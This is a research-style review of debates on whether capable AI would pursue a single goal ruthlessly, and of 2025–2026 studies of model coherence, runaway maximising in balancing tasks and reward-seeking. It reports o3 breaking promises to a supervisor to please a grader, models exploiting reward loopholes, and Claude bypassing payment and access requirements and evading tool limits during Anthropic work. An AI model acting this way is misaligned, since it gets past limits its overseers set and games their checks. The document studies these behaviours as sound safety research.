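Thornley thinks a capable AI might not have complete preferences. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, but for many people it wouldn't. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

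Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to make it exploitable. Suppose the factory AI has no preference between boots and sandals, even when one option comes with an extra $1,000. It might convert from boots to sandals for free and then pay $1,000 to convert back, since at each step it doesn't prefer what it has to what it's offered. It would then be making boots again, with $1,000 less.

However, its preferences never forced it to do this. Thornley suggests that the AI can prevent the loss with a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The AI turned down free boots when it switched to sandals, so it now refuses to pay for boots. He shows that an agent can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what is coming, and it can reason backwards.

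Gustafsson rejects such policies. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so options it has already turned down shouldn't matter. But even if he is right about rationality, a capable AI might not obey his principle. Thornley's policy costs the AI no money, so neither the AI nor its makers would have a financial reason to abandon it.

Shah replied in the comments with a small theorem. He imagined an agent that sets a price for switching between any two states of the world, and proved that if nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences can't be circular. He acknowledged that the theorem assumes complete preferences, since the agent has a price for every switch. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. The two agreed on nearly all the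 facts, and also that theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, though Shah thinks there are plausible arguments of other kinds that AIs will have goals.

Thornley's point removes a proof, but the danger remains. An AI could have a gap in its preferences between boots and sandals and still prefer a trillion pairs of either to a million. It would not maximise expected utility, but people would have as much reason to worry about their farmland.

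### Different ways of having a goal

A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines making it better and better at its job. It might first control the windows as well as the heating, then upgrade the house and pay for research, and eventually build a mining empire, all to keep the room at the right temperature. She argues that people who predict disaster switch between different meanings of "goal-directed". Companies will want AIs that have goals in some sense, but perhaps not the sense that leads to a mining empire.

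Grace calls a system a pseudo-agent if it pushes towards a goal but doesn't maximise a utility function. Every real goal-directed system is a pseudo-agent, because exact maximisation takes too much computation. Some systems are much further from maximising than people are. A household robot might run on a huge set of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", which together keep the house tidy. It wouldn't look for strange new ways of tidying, and unless one of its rules led it to reflect on itself, nothing would push it to become more consistent.

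She expects buyers to prefer something well short of a maximiser if maximisers tend to do things their users didn't want. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to those who advance the company by unforeseen means. An AI at Walmart might therefore plan and forecast like somebody trying to make Walmart profitable, without considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains.

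Even a system that tries to become more consistent may fail. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. But it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, and likes bananas as much as oranges, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects such failures are less common than real improvements, but says she doesn't know.

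Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work answers objections like Grace's, or that a slightly different version of the case for concern avoids them. In one such version, an AI would need to be consistent only about gaining control, and only until it succeeded, so it need not be a perfect maximiser. A person can likewise take over a country while being inconsistent about coffee, exercise and the attention they pay to their children. Grace herself remarks that people seem close enough to maximisers "to be alarming".

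Her point about employers is harder to answer. It gives a reason to expect companies to avoid building the most single-minded systems, if they can identify them and no rival profits from building them first.

### Characters learned from people

Modern AI systems first learn to predict human writing, and this may shape how they pursue goals. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that pessimists tacitly assume an AI is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and will work out and use whatever means would achieve it. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are far more psychologically complex than this.

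On his account, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motives and personas from the text it learns from. Later training mostly selects among these rather than giving the model a completely new goal, though it can also teach the model how to do a task. A shoe-making AI that had learned how decent managers behave might never consider seizing the power grid to raise output, because decent managers don't make shoes that way.

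Amodei still thinks such models could be dangerous. He expects some of their odd behaviour to be coherent and persistent, and notes that models become more coherent over long periods as they learn to do longer tasks. A model might rebel because it has read many stories about rebellious AIs. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or believe it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. It might also have a power-hungry personality. None of these dangers requires an AI to derive all its behaviour from a single goal.

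Pessimists answered that they had never made the assumption, and Yudkowsky repeated that an AI's number of goals makes no difference. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that current models are best understood as psychologically complex, but thinks the complexity is a way of coping with their limitations. He expects it to disappear as the limitations do, and a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over it" and act more or less optimally. He says people also behave like this when they become advanced enough in some narrow field.

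His comparison with experts supports only part of this. A chess master makes fewer impulsive moves than a beginner and relies less on superstition, but doesn't care any less about friends, money or sleep. People seem to pursue a particular aim more consistently as they become more capable, without having fewer aims. Contrary to Mowshowitz, the "hot mess" theory predicts that more intelligent systems will be less coherent.

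Mowshowitz also argues that an AI could want power even if it didn't reason only about outcomes. An AI that tried to be virtuous or to follow a set of rules might conclude that becoming more powerful was good or permissible. This seems right, though much would depend on the virtues and the rules. An AI that wanted influence so that it could be generous would be less dangerous than one that wanted it for shoes, at least if people shared its idea of generosity.

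### Imitation and search

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, accepts that today's language models aren't ruthless. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He means it will lie, cheat and steal whenever that helps it, and won't care who lives or dies. His argument has four premises.

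1. **Impressive feats come from imitation or search.** An AI that starts and runs companies for years, or invents new sciences, can't be choosing its actions at random. Byrnes knows of only two explanations that work in practice. The AI may have learned to do what a skilled person would do, or it may want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about.
2. **Only search goes far beyond human knowledge.** A system that imitates people can do what they have done, and perhaps slightly more. But people themselves went from the Stone Age to modern industry without anyone to imitate.
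3. **Search is ruthless by default.** A search for the best way to achieve an outcome considers any means available. A goal such as "it's good if the human is happy" becomes "maximise the probability that the human is happy", and drugging the human by force is one way to do that. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".
4. **People will keep working until they can build such a system.** AIs that could invent whole new industries would be worth vast sums, so companies will either adapt language models to search with full power or replace them with something that does.

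If all four are true, the humanlike characters that Amodei describes are a passing stage in AI development. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to replace language models, but says his argument hardly depends on that prediction.

One commenter doubted that imitation and search are the only two possibilities, since people learn a great deal just from being surprised, which doesn't seem to be either. Another suggested that a model could think for a long time, keep its best work and train on that. Byrnes answered that some of the work would contain mistakes and later thinking would build on them, so the model would get worse after enough rounds with nothing to check the results against. This argument is plausible for a system whose only check is its own judgement, but less so where experiments or calculations can expose its errors.

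### Solving problems that people could not

AI's mathematical results from autumn 2026 test the claim that only search goes far beyond human knowledge. In September, according to Live Science, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

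The results count against Byrnes's view if the systems owed their ability mainly to human writing. He argues that language models in general get their ability this way, and that this is why they can't get far ahead of people. A model that learned mathematics by imitating mathematicians, and then solved problems that all of them had failed to solve, would show that imitation can produce more ability than he thinks. The model might also keep the humanlike restraint it learned along with the mathematics.

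They support Byrnes if the AI succeeded mainly through search. A computer can check a proof, so a system can try an enormous number of ideas and keep those that work, and training can reward it for doing so. On this reading, AI overtook human mathematicians once its developers relied less on imitation, as Byrnes would expect.

A finished proof doesn't show which reading is right, but Byrnes suggested evidence that would help. He would be puzzled if a model trained entirely by rewarding correct answers, with no human text, turned out not to be ruthless. He might also be puzzled if training by reward produced results that the original imitating model had practically no chance of reaching (for example, 1 in 10¹⁰⁰), however cleverly its answers were sampled. Anyone with access to the original models could try to estimate that chance for the new proofs.

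He could also reply that solving one problem isn't enough. He imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world and leaving them for the equivalent of thousands of years. To pass his test, they would have to invent whole fields of knowledge, and then further fields based on those, without human help. But people had already posed the Navier–Stokes problem and developed much of the mathematics around it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, though OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, the result went less far beyond human knowledge than it appeared to.

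Byrnes expects language models to fail the sealed-box test because of how they learn. He thinks a model that had watched a thousand people study a new branch of mathematics for a month would learn the subject, along with the usual misunderstandings, but he doubts it would learn how to make sense of a subject nobody had yet invented. The autumn results make his view less plausible, since inventing a new construction takes some of the same ability. But they don't settle whether a model could keep building on its own inventions for centuries.

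AI systems that search for proofs are also poor evidence about whether capable AI would be ruthless. When a program checks the proofs, there is little room for cheating, so even a ruthless search would usually end in a real proof. An AI searching for ways to sell more shoes would have many more opportunities to gain by deceiving people.

### Whether search could keep humanlike restraint

Most people plan, invent and pursue outcomes without being ruthless. Several of Byrnes's commenters therefore asked why an AI that started by imitating people couldn't become much better at pursuing goals while keeping a humanlike conscience. One put the chance of this at more than 50 per cent for AIs of roughly human ability. Such an AI would be like a very good scientist or entrepreneur who wants results but won't do anything very dangerous to get them.

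Byrnes replies that human restraint comes from social instincts that evolution built into the brain, and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI an equivalent. Imitation may provide a substitute at first, but he expects continued learning to dilute it. Suppose an AI is originally trained on one unit of data, then learns from one more unit in each century it spends in the sealed box. The original data makes up half of the total after one century, but only 1 per cent after 99. The rest comes from whatever process selects which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this process has to select ideas by their results, or errors will build up.

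The commenter replied that developers could keep training the AI's character as well. If they reserved 5 per cent of each new unit of training data for this, character training's share would never fall below 5 per cent. The AI could also interpret new experiences in the light of its existing values, as people do, and check that it still accepted those values. A fixed share of the data addresses the concern about dilution, but it doesn't guarantee a fixed influence on behaviour. An AI might learn to behave well in character training and ruthlessly elsewhere.

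Another commenter argued that ruthlessness often doesn't pay. Someone who pretended to care about their friends and exploited them at every safe opportunity would probably end up with fewer friends. Suppose that an AI gains 10 points each time it cheats successfully and loses 1,000 if its overseers catch it. If it has a 98 per cent chance of getting away with it, cheating is worth

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2 points,

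so following the rules is better. If the chance rises to 99.9 per cent, cheating is worth about 9 points. Developers can also watch everything an AI does, and may be able to examine its internal workings, so they might keep the risk high enough.

Byrnes answered that a ruthless AI could follow the rules whenever that earned more reward. A clever ruthless AI can notice and copy whatever a kind one does to earn its reward, so the reward doesn't favour kindness in training. He also thinks keeping up the pretence isn't hard, since people easily switch between discussing a television character and discussing the actor. The commenter replied that detection would improve along with deception. Humans also evolved among others who were getting better at both, and most came to care about their friends.

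This is the strongest evidence that a capable planner can have a conscience. Byrnes accepts that it makes a solution for AI probable, but he doesn't consider it conclusive. To become kind, a person may need to grow up in a human body, among other people and at human speed, and developers can't easily give an AI that sort of childhood.

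## What tests of AI systems show about single-minded behaviour

Byrnes predicts that capable AIs will be ruthless, while Amodei describes today's models as having a mixture of humanlike motives. Tests of existing models can show whether anything resembling the shoe maximiser has started to appear, though they can't settle what future models will be like. Researchers have tested whether models make the same mistakes each time, whether they stop when they have enough, and whether they pursue reward at the expense of their task.

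### Steady errors and scattered errors

An AI pursuing the wrong goal should fail in much the same way every time, while the failures of an AI with no settled goal should vary. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this contrast to study how more capable models are likely to fail. It tested the "hot mess" theory, proposed in 2023 by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, which holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to explain by a single goal.

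Their method splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely its attempts scatter around that average. Suppose that four times, a company orders exactly 100 pairs of shoes from each of three AIs. Each AI's error is the average squared distance between its results and 100.

| Pairs made on the four occasions | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
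|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 100, 112, 100, 112 | 36 | 36 | 72 | 50% |

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. The AI in the first row makes too many shoes every time, as if it were aiming at the wrong number. The AI in the second row makes the right number on average, but each time it makes either too many or too few.

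Multiple-choice questions need a different formula, because answers such as B and D can't be meaningfully averaged. Hägele and colleagues had the models give a probability to each answer, and measured the error as −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the right answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on its first attempt and 0.1 on its second. Another gives it 0.3 both times. Both models have an average error of about 1.20. The second model's error is all bias, because it gives the same probability each time. The first model's attempts average out at 0.5 (the method averages logarithms and then rescales), which gives a bias of 0.69. The remaining 0.51 is variance, so its error-incoherence is about 42 per cent.

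Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 60 to 5 and variance falls from 40 to 15, total error drops from 100 to 20, but error-incoherence rises from 40 to 75 per cent. A model that is more incoherent in this sense may therefore be more reliable than the one it replaces.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

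The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions and questions about AI safety. They also fixed bugs in real software, and automated tests checked the fixes. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because hard questions take longer and produce more varied guesses, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent with one another.

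Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time it was asked the safety question about disconnecting the AI. A shoe maximiser would have a settled view on disconnection, though it might not reveal it.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

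The researchers also trained their own models, of various sizes, to imitate a program that has exactly one goal. The program looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and A determines how steep the bowl is in each direction. The program takes steps of a fixed length downhill. Each model learned from examples of a position and the program's next step, then had to find its own way down from a new starting point. Larger models got closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow a long route to it.

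This experiment is the closest to the thought experiment, because the models copy a single-minded optimiser, though a harmless one. But the training examples showed only positions that the original program had reached, so the models had no practice at recovering from their own mistakes, and small errors could build up. Training that rewarded them for reaching the bottom might have corrected this.

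Other evidence for the theory comes from a survey by Sohl-Dickstein. One group ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged something to be, the less coherent the second tended to judge it. These rankings are only impressions, and people may find it easier to name a single goal for an ant than for a university because they know less about ants.

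Hägele and colleagues also suggest a theoretical reason for incoherence. A language model moves from one internal state to the next as it writes, and only a tiny fraction of all the systems that move in this way optimise a fixed goal. This resembles the argument that most possible reward functions favour gaining power, and it has the same weakness, which is that training doesn't pick a system at random. Developers are also spending a great deal to make models better at reaching goals.

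Inconsistency is also fairly easy to reduce when an AI can try again. With o4-mini, averaging E attempts at a science question cut the variance to about 1/E of its original value and left the bias unchanged. If bias² is 0.2 and variance is 0.8, averaging 32 attempts cuts the variance to 0.025, and error-incoherence falls from 80 to 11 per cent. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is impractical for actions in the world, which an AI often can't undo. A shoe-making AI couldn't average 32 purchases of the same farmland, but it could draw up 32 plans and compare them before buying anything.

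### Whether wrong answers reveal goals

An AI could pursue one goal consistently and still make scattered mistakes about how to reach it. A beginner at chess, for example, wants to win every game but loses in a different way each time, so nearly all of the error in the beginner's moves is variance. Exam questions measure mainly this kind of mistake. A model that secretly wanted shoes would have no reason to get a chemistry question wrong, so its wrong answers would be evidence of how well it knows chemistry, not of its goal.

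Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with a definite right answer because bias has no meaning without one. They say that finding hidden goals remains important. For open-ended safety questions, they measured only how much the answers varied, by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers could differ a lot on this measure and still recommend the same action. The software repairs are better evidence about conduct because they required a series of actions and the tests checked what the code did, but somebody had still assigned the goal.

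The researchers divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. Their most important qualification is that they believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. They worry that a large second gap would come to account for most of the error as models became more capable.

Suppose the company wants 100 pairs of shoes a week but mistakenly rewards its AI for making 150. A clumsy AI makes 120 pairs one week and 180 the next, so part of its error is variance. A highly capable AI makes exactly 150 every week, so its error is all bias, and its greater ability has made the mistake more consistent. Hägele and colleagues therefore think their results make research on reward hacking (getting a high reward by cheating) and misspecified goals relatively more important.

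They expect that advanced AIs working on complex tasks will more often cause something like industrial accidents than steadily pursue a misaligned goal. This is a reasonable reading of how the models of 2025 failed when the objective was about right, but it is less clear that it holds for later systems. Amodei expects models to become more coherent as they learn to do longer tasks, and OpenAI's agents have since worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for more than three days. Errors may still become less consistent towards the end of a task, but this may become serious only on increasingly long tasks.

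### Models that were told to keep a balance

Inconsistency would do little to protect people if an AI that lost track of its instructions tended to do too much of one thing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested for this tendency in two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did each task, a simple text simulation, ten times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model saw the current figures and the run's full history, and replied with one or two numbers.

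In one task, each model had to keep a single level near a target, as a body does with its temperature or blood sugar. The model could add to the level but not reduce it, and random changes moved it up or down. Both models largely succeeded, and could stop adding and wait when the level was high enough.

Both models sometimes failed badly when they had to manage two independent levels. They earned a point for each unit they added. Once a level was more than 10 units from its target, they lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. In one run, GPT-4o mini began sensibly, then started adding to the second level, B, long after it had passed its target.

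| Step | Units added to B | B's distance above its target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 44 | 75 | 871 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

At step 99, the model gained 325 points for what it added and lost more than 100,000 for the excess. It had access to both figures. Meanwhile, it kept the first level within a few units of its target.

Another task closely resembled the problem of dividing resources between two goals whose value rises with the logarithm of the amount. The model had 10 units to divide at each step. The totals for the two goals began at 110 and 120, and the model lost points for imbalance between them, so the best policy was to keep them roughly equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all 10 to the first goal every time. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. The last 10 units added about 0.9 points, but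 would have added about 6.3 if they had gone to the second goal. The model also lost 460 points at that step because of the imbalance. Explicitly telling the models that they needed to balance the goals improved results, but some runs still failed.

The models behaved like runaway maximisers in these runs, but it isn't clear that they were maximising anything. A shoe maximiser makes more shoes because doing so furthers its goal, whereas GPT-4o mini was losing points heavily. Many of its additions followed a pattern: 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and so on. Language models are very good at continuing patterns, and one explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer is that the model increasingly copies its own recent actions and stops responding to the task. They also suggest that models may fall back on a general assumption that more reward is better, or that training has taught them to add up separate objectives,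 which favours putting everything into one.

Running the same tasks without the history would help to separate these explanations. If the models still overshot with none of their earlier output to copy, that would suggest a real tendency to maximise. They didn't need the history to do well, since the current figures were enough.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report examples of failures but no overall failure rates, and in some runs the models did well from start to finish. Their results therefore show that such lapses happen, but not how common they are. Both models were also already old and small by 2026. Pihlakas and Kuriakose plan a further test with goods that are useful only together. They give the example that extra right shoes are nearly worthless to someone who has only one left shoe. An AI that only counted shoes would value those extra shoes as much as matching ones.

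### Whether training teaches models to seek reward

In a real AI, the single goal that shoes represent in the thought experiment could be reward itself. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores a model's work on many different tasks. The model might learn to care about each task, or it might learn to do whatever the grader will score highly. Either way, it will behave the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

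*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model sides with graders over users. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that graders prefer double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. If each used the marks it believed graders preferred, the model was siding with graders over users.

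Telling a model what the grader wants works less well, because the model may suspect that it is being tested. In one example, GPT-5.5 was told that the grader and the user wanted different things, recognised this as a test, and submitted the code that the user would want. To check their method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

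Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. One test forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
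|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In each case the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late version mostly acted against what it took to be its developer's wishes. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding tests, though more in some than others. The balance between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little.

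Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, but their test doesn't tell the two apart. A shoe maximiser in training would belong to the second group, since pleasing the grader would help it keep its goal. They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that may vary between settings. For example, a model might think about graders when it writes code and about the user's feelings when it chats.

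The finding may not apply to every model trained in this way. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it is evidence against the idea that any such training turns a model into a reward-seeker.

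A mathematical framework may help to explain the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

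Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If all of them use one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, a trick specific to one task can earn reward only 10 times, but the habit of working out what the grader wants is useful in all 10,000 attempts. This complicates Thorstad's hope that broader training will make serious errors less likely. Varied tasks can expose a narrow mistake, such as collecting keys instead of opening chests, but they can't expose a model that correctly guesses what every grader wants.

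Two smaller studies suggest that models can learn broader behaviour from reward than their makers intended. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, including one where the model could interfere with its own reward and one where it marked its own work. Models often learned to use the loopholes, although nobody had told them to. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model only for its own winnings in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other. The model learned to betray its cooperative opponent. Afterwards it was also more selfish in other tests, such as one in which a player decides how to split a sum of money, though it was still far from a model that wants nothing but winnings.

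### Persistence at a task

AI systems have also shown persistence outside experiments designed to measure it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions Claude took during testing and ordinary work at the company. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a payment or access-token requirement for data, and evaded the limits of a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than some security incidents it had reported earlier that year.

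Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's automated monitors found no case in which a model had broken out of a properly sealed test environment to reach something it shouldn't. The monitors did find models exploiting mistakes that people had made in setting up the environments.

A shoe maximiser would also work around obstacles, but these incidents aren't clear early signs of one, because other motives could produce the same behaviour. Suppose someone asks Claude for a list of leather suppliers, and it finds a way past the fee on a trade website. It may want the list only until it has finished the task. It may want a high score from a grader, whether or not a grader is present. Or it may have no aim at all, only a habit, learned in training, of trying another way when the first one fails.

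The AI's later behaviour is more informative. An AI that cares only about its assigned task stops when it has delivered the list, and if its next task is to write a poem, it works just as hard on that. An AI with a final goal of making shoes would treat the end of the task as a setback. It would try to use the next task to further shoe production, and would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to change its goal. In Anthropic's examples, Claude oversteps limits during particular tasks, but none shows it pursuing one aim across unrelated tasks.

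An AI without such loyalty can still do harm, because even a goal with a deadline gives it reasons to seize resources until the deadline passes. The difference between a task and a final goal protects people less as the tasks they assign become longer and more ambitious.

### Which part of the objection each result affects

The evidence on reward-seeking is mainly relevant to how many goals a model has. In the late version of o3, beliefs about the grader affected choices as different as punctuation and keeping a promise, so one aim can influence much of what a model does. But an aim can do that without being the model's only goal, and Olmo 3 didn't show the effect at all. The balancing tasks also show that a model with two stated goals may act on only one of them.

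The results on limits are mixed. The small models kept to a target when they had one thing to manage, but sometimes didn't when they had two. Claude's workarounds involved limits on the means an AI may use, not on how much it should produce, and an AI could keep to one kind of limit while breaking the other.

Hägele and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on consistency, and it supports the critics, at least for models of 2025 with well-chosen objectives. The o3 results support the opposite view, since the model's tendency to side with the grader became stronger during training. The balancing tasks show why inconsistency is not always reassuring. Pihlakas and Kuriakose's models were inconsistent in that they abandoned their instructions after many steps of good behaviour, but some of them then repeated the same harmful action until the run ended.
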